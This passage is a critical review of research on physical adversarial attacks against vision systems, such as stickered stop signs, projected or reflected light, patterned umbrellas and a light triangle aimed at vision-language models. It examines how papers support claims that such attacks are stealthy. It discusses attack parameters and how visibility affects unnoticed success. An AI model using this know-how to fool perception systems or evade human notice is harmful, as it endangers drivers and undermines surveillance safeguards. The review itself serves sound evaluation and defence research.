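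The road patch was easier to notice because the car swerved and hit a truck. More than half of the 43 people who saw this video mentioned the condition of the road, and several mistook the patch for ice or water. People in both groups generally did not believe that someone had caused the problem on purpose.

People may also dismiss an alteration because they assume a computer can cope with it. *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, 2022) studied how drivers judge an AI system's ability to read a maliciously altered stop sign. Zhang and colleagues report that those drivers had more faith in the system than expected. In a later experiment with attacked and scrambled road signs, Garcia, Chen and colleagues found that people rated the AI as less capable than themselves. But someone who thinks a computer reads signs worse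 than a person does can still expect it to recognise a stop sign with a few stickers.

### Stop signs in virtual reality

*Avara* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eyes of drivers in a virtual self-driving car. The paper gives 60 participants in some places, but its main results cover 89. The car stopped at a normal stop sign and then at a dirty one, but it did not stop at a third, attacked sign unless the driver took over. The attacks included stickers, shadows of three strengths and a projected-light pattern, with two digital noise attacks for comparison.

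Before the first drive, the researchers told participants only that they were testing the system's usability. In that drive, 42% took control at the attacked sign. The researchers then explained adversarial attacks, showed examples and repeated the drive with a different attacked sign. This time, 64% took control. The share who correctly reported that the car had behaved abnormally at the third junction rose from 64% to 84%.

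Teaching people about attacks probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much. By the second drive, participants had already seen the car run through the third junction, and the attacked sign was at the third junction again. A driver could also take over because the car wasn't slowing down, without noticing the attack on the sign. One participant took control at every junction because they didn't trust the car.

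In a pilot test, many people had trouble making out the pattern on the sign, so Ma and colleagues brightened the scene and slowed the car from 45 to 30 miles per hour. These changes made people's reactions easier to study, but they also mean that 42% is not a general estimate of how many drivers would respond to an attacked sign. The figure might have been lower at the original speed and light level.

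How long people looked at an attack and how abnormal they found it didn't always match whether they took control. They looked at the projected-light pattern longer than at most attacks and found it more abnormal, but only 52% took control when they met it, compared with 81% for the shadow attack. These percentages can't all come from the first drive, where the overall rate was 42%, so they are safer as a comparison between attacks than as absolute rates. The light pattern was also only a picture on a virtual sign, with no visible beam or roadside projector.

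One driver saw the faintest of the three shadows but thought it looked normal. Researchers would count this as a failure for the attacker if they asked only whether people saw the shadow, but as a success if they asked whether the sign looked odd.

Pixel norms again predicted people's responses poorly. Across the eight altered signs, how often people took control had a correlation of 0.43 with the L1 norm but −0.18 with the L2 norm. The L2 norm also had a correlation of −0.39 with how abnormal people thought the signs looked, so signs with larger L2 changes tended to look slightly more normal. With so few signs, these correlations are too uncertain to show which norm is better.

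In a driving-simulator experiment, Li, Gao and colleagues gave some drivers explanations from the car's own system (*Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*). Their preliminary results suggest that the benefit of these explanations depended on the type of attack. Some attacks that seem covert to uninformed drivers could therefore lose much more of their advantage than others once the car explains what it has detected.

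## How attack papers support their claims to be covert

Researchers often call a physical attack stealthy or natural without testing whether people notice it. Two groups have counted the justifications or measures that papers use to support such claims.

### Counting the evidence

As background to their ratings of simulated cars, Li and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty (42%) emphasised that their attack was natural or stealthy, but 11 of these had no experiment to support the claim. Five used human tests, but the procedures varied widely and often did not account for how much less natural the attacks looked than ordinary images. The other four presumably used another kind of test, such as a computed image measure.

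Eleven of the 20 papers, probably including some of those already mentioned, claimed that their pattern closely imitated a natural image. Li and colleagues doubt that this is enough, and their ratings support that doubt, because even harmless paintings made a car look less natural.

The count shows how common untested claims were by 2023, but an untested claim can still be true. The ratings give some reason to doubt these claims. AdvCam and DAS both claimed to look more natural than other attacks, but people rated them third and fourth out of five. The count also covers only twenty papers. Even if they were a random sample of papers claiming stealth, the true share without an experiment could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

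In 2019, Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms to measure attacks. Each of the 27 had more than 100 citations. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, 50% used norms because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason.

Because these papers were influential, the count shows what later researchers were likely to copy. It is weaker evidence about physical attacks, because norms are used mainly in digital ones. Using a norm to keep results comparable also doesn't amount to claiming that an attack is covert. Sen and colleagues' own experiment conflicts only with the papers that assumed norms match human perception.

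A more recent survey suggests that the gap remains. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 papers published from 2016 to 2024. They cite 28 papers that reported an attack success rate and ten that reported how closely the model's features for two faces matched, but their list of common metrics has none for how visible an attack is to people. The nearest is the number of queries an attacker sends to the model, and a low number hides the attack from the system's operator, not from a passer-by. They conclude that physical imperceptibility has no widely accepted metric and that most research does not assess it quantitatively.

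Backdoor research has the same problem. Reviewers of the study by Tajalli and colleagues for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy called stealthiness "a widely used but inconsistently quantified property".

Surveys can also pass on untested claims. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes smaller patches as "considerably less detectable to human observers" but gives no detection rate, so readers can't compare the claim with other results. It does quantify effectiveness, reporting a gain of about 20% for another patch technique.

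### Reflected light

The attack in *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reflects sunlight onto an object in coloured shapes. The paper describes this kind of light as "extremely stealthy", but the only metric it uses to evaluate the attack is the success rate.

The reflected-light attack is described as stealthy partly because the attacker doesn't have to approach the object. Working from a distance makes the attacker harder to catch but doesn't affect how visible the light is. The idea for the attack came from how strong reflected light can disturb drivers and cause accidents, which suggests that people do notice it.

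The most successful versions were also easier to see than some others. On 1,000 digital photographs, a thin coloured line fooled six classifiers 78% of the time on average, while a hexagon fooled them 99.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues say the line is hard to see at a glance. For the larger shapes, they argue only that people can still recognise what is underneath, which doesn't mean people would fail to notice the hexagon.

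The hexagon beat two patch attacks by about 60 and 28 percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their shapes affect more of the image than the patches do, but they don't report how much more. Their search allows a radius of up to half the image's shorter side, so a hexagon could cover as much as 65% of a square image. They say one of the patch attacks may need to cover 8% of the image to work well. The comparison therefore can't show which kind of attack is stronger at a given size.

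For the physical test, the researchers shone light of eight colours onto six printed pictures and photographed them from two metres away. The attack succeeded in 39 of 48 photographs with sunlight and 42 of 48 with a flashlight. The researchers did not ask observers whether the light looked odd.

### A triangle of light and two settings

In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method against vision-language models, which can caption a photograph or answer questions about it. Their attack shines a coloured triangle onto part of a scene. They call light attacks particularly stealthy because lighting is everywhere and often looks natural. They set the triangle's transparency to 0.5 and its radius factor to 0.2 to balance effectiveness with "visual stealthiness".

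The radius factor limits the size of the triangle, which has to fit inside a circle. The circle's radius can be at most 0.2 times the picture's shorter side, so in a square picture the largest possible triangle covers

(3√3 / 4) × 0.2² ≈ 5.2% of the area

Despite its name, a higher transparency value makes the triangle more opaque. With ordinary blending, a value of 0.5 moves each pixel halfway towards the colour of the light:

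new value = 0.5 × old value + 0.5 × light's value

A mid-grey value of 128 becomes about 192 under a light value of 255, a change of 64 steps, which is eight times the usual digital budget of 8/255. A pixel that already has the light's colour doesn't change. The same setting can therefore produce a glaring triangle on one surface and an invisible one on another.

Zhao and colleagues chose the transparency and radius factor after measuring success rates. Success was low at transparencies below 0.3, improved substantially at 0.5 and levelled off towards 0.7. A radius factor of 0.3 worked better than 0.2, but they rejected it because the triangle would look like "a broad global occlusion". At that radius factor, the largest triangle covers about 12% of a square picture.

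The team measured how much a larger triangle increased the attack's success, but judged the loss of stealth themselves, without testing observers or reporting an image measure. Choosing 0.2 over 0.3 may well have made the light less obvious, but that doesn't show that people would overlook it at 0.2. The team filmed real objects with and without the light, so they already had most of what they needed to measure a colour difference or run a small human test.

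### Grades without a criterion

A table in *VIPA* grades the stealthiness of projector attacks as low, medium or high and briefly describes how each one looks. An early attack that changes single projector pixels gets "low" for its obvious squares. OPAD gets "medium" for its structured patterns, and SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA itself get "high". The table gives no numerical criterion for the grades.

The VIPA team measured its attack against SPAA and CAPAA, but all three have the same grade. The grades separate these attacks only from older ones that were not in the measured comparison. The team also had a stake in the result, because one member, Bingyao Huang, co-created SPAA.

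Human ratings put three of these attacks in the opposite order. For their survey *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision* (2022, revised 2024), Wei, Tang and colleagues had 30 people rate the stealthiness of many attacks on a scale from 0.2 (very poor) to 1 (very good).

| Projector attack | Grade in *VIPA* | Human stealthiness score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel attack | Low | 0.64 |
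| OPAD | Medium | 0.28 |
| SPAA | High | 0.23 |

The ratings don't prove the grades wrong, because the question was only "Rate the stealthiness" and raters may have judged different things, such as the pattern on the object or the projector beside it. The strength of the pattern also matters, since SPAA can be faint or strong depending on its threshold. Without a stated observer, viewing condition and threshold, readers can't decide between "high" and 0.23.

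### An umbrella among other umbrellas

*FlyTrap* (2025) presents an umbrella with a printed pattern that misleads camera systems designed to follow a person. The paper claims that carrying the umbrella would look natural, and it did test this claim, with 200 people recruited online. Participants watched a video of someone holding an umbrella in a crowd on a day without sun. They answered questions about using umbrellas when it isn't raining, and compared the attack umbrella with eight from ordinary shops. The researchers concluded that the pattern didn't make their umbrella stand out.

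This test is useful because the shop umbrellas provide a harmless baseline, like the painted car in Li and colleagues' study. The result covers one umbrella seen on a screen, so it doesn't show that printed attacks in general look ordinary. But it is much better evidence of covertness than a success rate or a verbal grade.

### Combining six scores into one

Wei and colleagues wanted a single measure for comparing all physical attacks. In the first version of their survey, Wei and colleagues had described a three-way conflict between effectiveness, stealthiness and robustness, and noted that stealthiness had no quantitative metric. The 2024 revision introduced hiPAA, the score that *ProjAttacker* later used for projected light on faces. It is a weighted sum of six criteria, each on a scale up to 1:

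- **Effectiveness (weight 0.3):** the share of the model's accuracy that the attack removes. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the score is 0.75.
- **Robustness (0.2):** how many of six variations the attack takes into account, namely other models, lighting, background, distance, angle and rotation. Three out of six gives 0.5.
- **Stealthiness (0.2):** the average human rating from 1 to 5, divided by 5.
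- **Aesthetics (0.1):** a human rating of how acceptable the visible pattern looks, scored in the same way.
- **Practicability (0.1):** a human rating of how feasible the attack is, also scored in the same way.
- **Economics (0.1):** a score for cost, based on published figures or an estimate. Cheaper attacks score higher.

The weights reflect how important Wei and colleagues consider each criterion. Changing them can reverse a ranking, for example between SLAP and AdvLS. Both attacks use light to hide traffic signs from detectors, SLAP with a projector and AdvLS with a laser pointer.

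| Criterion | SLAP | AdvLS |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Robustness | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Stealthiness | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Aesthetics | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Practicability | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Economics | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **Total with the published weights** | **0.73** | **0.69** |
| **Total with stealthiness at 0.3 and effectiveness at 0.2** | **0.66** | **0.71** |

SLAP wins with the published weights. If stealthiness and effectiveness exchange weights, AdvLS wins, although neither attack has changed.

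Very different attacks can also get the same total. A printed patch that makes a classifier output "toaster" and a translucent sticker on a camera lens both total 0.66, but the patch scores 1.00 for effectiveness and 0.24 for stealthiness, while the sticker scores 0.49 and 0.88. A high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, so an attack that every rater considered "very poor" at hiding could still total 0.84.

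Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. The robustness score depends on how many variations the researchers considered, not on how well the attack coped with them. Four attacks on infrared person detectors have an average stealthiness of 1.00 from 30 ratings, so every rater would have had to give the top mark. People disagreed far more about the cars in Li and colleagues' study. The same four attacks scored only about 0.26 for aesthetics, which is meant to describe a pattern that people can see. The raters may have thought that nobody would guess the patches' purpose, or may have judged infrared images.

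Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights won't suit every situation and suggest that users could set their own. They also advise caution about effectiveness, because the accuracy figures come from papers that used different datasets and test procedures.

The separate scores behind a composite show trade-offs that a success rate leaves out. This is the best argument for a composite, but adding the scores together hides those trade-offs again. Among seven attacks on vehicle detectors, for instance, none scored above 0.4 for stealthiness, although one reduced the model's accuracy by 94%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the stealthiness scores are low because a car is a large object of one colour, so any alteration shows. Someone protecting a guarded entrance and someone protecting an unattended camera could weight the same six scores differently, but the published total applies one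 set of weights to both.

### Success rates at unknown sizes

Without an agreed measure of size, a higher success rate may only mean that an attacker made a larger or more obvious change. Zhao and colleagues compared their triangle with three other light attacks on the same 300 photographs. OpenAI's CLIP, one of the models tested, labelled 93% of the clean photographs correctly. Its accuracy was still 93% under an attack that imitates natural light, but fell to 79% under a shadow attack, 51% under an attack that changes the illumination and 11% under the triangle. Using the same photographs made the comparison fairer, but the paper doesn't show how visible each attack was, so the triangle may be a better attack, a more obvious one or both.

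Patch attacks are also hard to compare when their tests differ. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) has a table that lists published results for earlier attacks beside results for its new attack, which it tested under its own protocol. The paper discloses this in the caption, and the table is a reasonable overview of the field. However, it can't show which attack is best, because the differences in results may come from the patch size, the detector or the test images.

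A simple calculation shows how much visibility could matter. Suppose attack A fools a camera in 90 of 100 attempts and attack B in 60. People notice A in 80% of attempts and B in 20%, and whenever they notice an attack, they stop it. If noticing has nothing to do with whether the attack fools the camera, then

- A succeeds unnoticed in 90 × 0.2 = 18 attempts
- B succeeds unnoticed in 60 × 0.8 = 48 attempts

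Attack A is the greater threat unless people are watching, in which case B is. Readers of a paper that reports only success rates would rank A first in both cases.

### Risk too high or too low

An unsupported claim of stealth can make an attack seem more dangerous than it is. If a paper describes a coloured light on a stop sign as nearly invisible, a manufacturer may spend money on a defence against something that passers-by would report. Success rates measured in digital tests often drop in physical ones, so citing them can exaggerate the danger further.

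Dismissing an attack because it looks conspicuous in a paper is also a mistake. People may not mention a pattern even when it is visible, and drivers mostly didn't when they described the video of the attacked stop sign. The attacker may also need very little time. A projected pattern that needs two seconds to make a car brake could cause harm before a witness can react, even if everyone nearby sees it, whereas a sticker that has to work for weeks gives people many chances to remove it.

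The choice of sensor can also distort the estimate. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, warn that results from colour cameras alone "may misstate practical risk in either direction". A printed shirt that hides someone from a colour camera may do nothing against a system that also has a thermal camera, so the colour result overstates the danger. A heated patch may hide its wearer from the thermal camera but barely affect the colour picture, so a colour test would miss the danger.

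### What researchers should report

Researchers have called for common test procedures in several surveys. Wang and colleagues noted in their 2022 survey of physical attacks that the field had no unified evaluation process and that most physical tests used photographs from one fixed position. They called for a complete standard for such tests. Guesmi and colleagues expected user studies to remain crucial despite their subjectivity, and recommended combining them with computed measures. In 2026, *AdvScene* still described evaluation as limited and proposed testing patches across whole scenes.

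Dela Cruz and colleagues ask researchers who study surveillance attacks to report how long an attack lasts, how it affects different sensors and how realistic its carrier is. The carrier is the object that holds the pattern, such as a board, a shirt or a heated garment.

The number of consecutive misses matters because a surveillance system usually combines many frames. Suppose a person is in view for 100 frames, or four seconds at 25 frames per second, and an attack makes the detector miss the person in 50 of them. If every second frame is a miss, tracking software that can bridge gaps of ten frames never loses the person. If the 50 misses come in a row, the person goes undetected for two seconds. The attack's success rate per frame is 50% in both cases. Zhao and colleagues' video tests of the light triangle use a per-frame rate, so they don't show whether a system that combines frames would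 have recovered.

Of the three, the realism of the carrier is closest to covertness. A large printed board would attract attention in a station, while a patterned shirt might not, and some garments work only when the wearer activates them. Dela Cruz and colleagues say that tests should cover whether an attack is always active and how easily people can tell the garment from ordinary clothing.

They also describe five stages of testing:

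1. digital tests on a single model
2. laboratory tests with a printed or wearable pattern at short range
3. changes in distance and camera
4. tracking over many frames
5. visible and thermal cameras together, including attacks that the wearer can switch on

They say, without giving a count, that most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five. Their proposal would make claims about surveillance risk much easier to judge, but it has no unit for visibility, so two researchers could follow it fully and still disagree about whether a shirt is covert.

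### Official standards

In AI 100-2, a report on attacks against machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines adversarial examples as similar to the original, but doesn't name a metric or set a threshold. It mentions similarity "according to certain distance metrics" only as an example of how to judge this. The report also describes these attacks as often imperceptible to humans, but doesn't require them to be.

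Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* to provide common terms, a classification of attacks and a discussion of defences, and to inform other standards and future practice guides. A paper can therefore use NIST's terms correctly and still choose its own measure of size.

ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, has a part on formal methods, which can provide guarantees like the certificates for pixel norms and patches. Before anyone can prove such a guarantee for a real sticker or lamp, they have to specify the sizes, positions, surfaces, lighting and cameras it should cover. Even then, a proof about the model wouldn't show whether a person would notice the attack.
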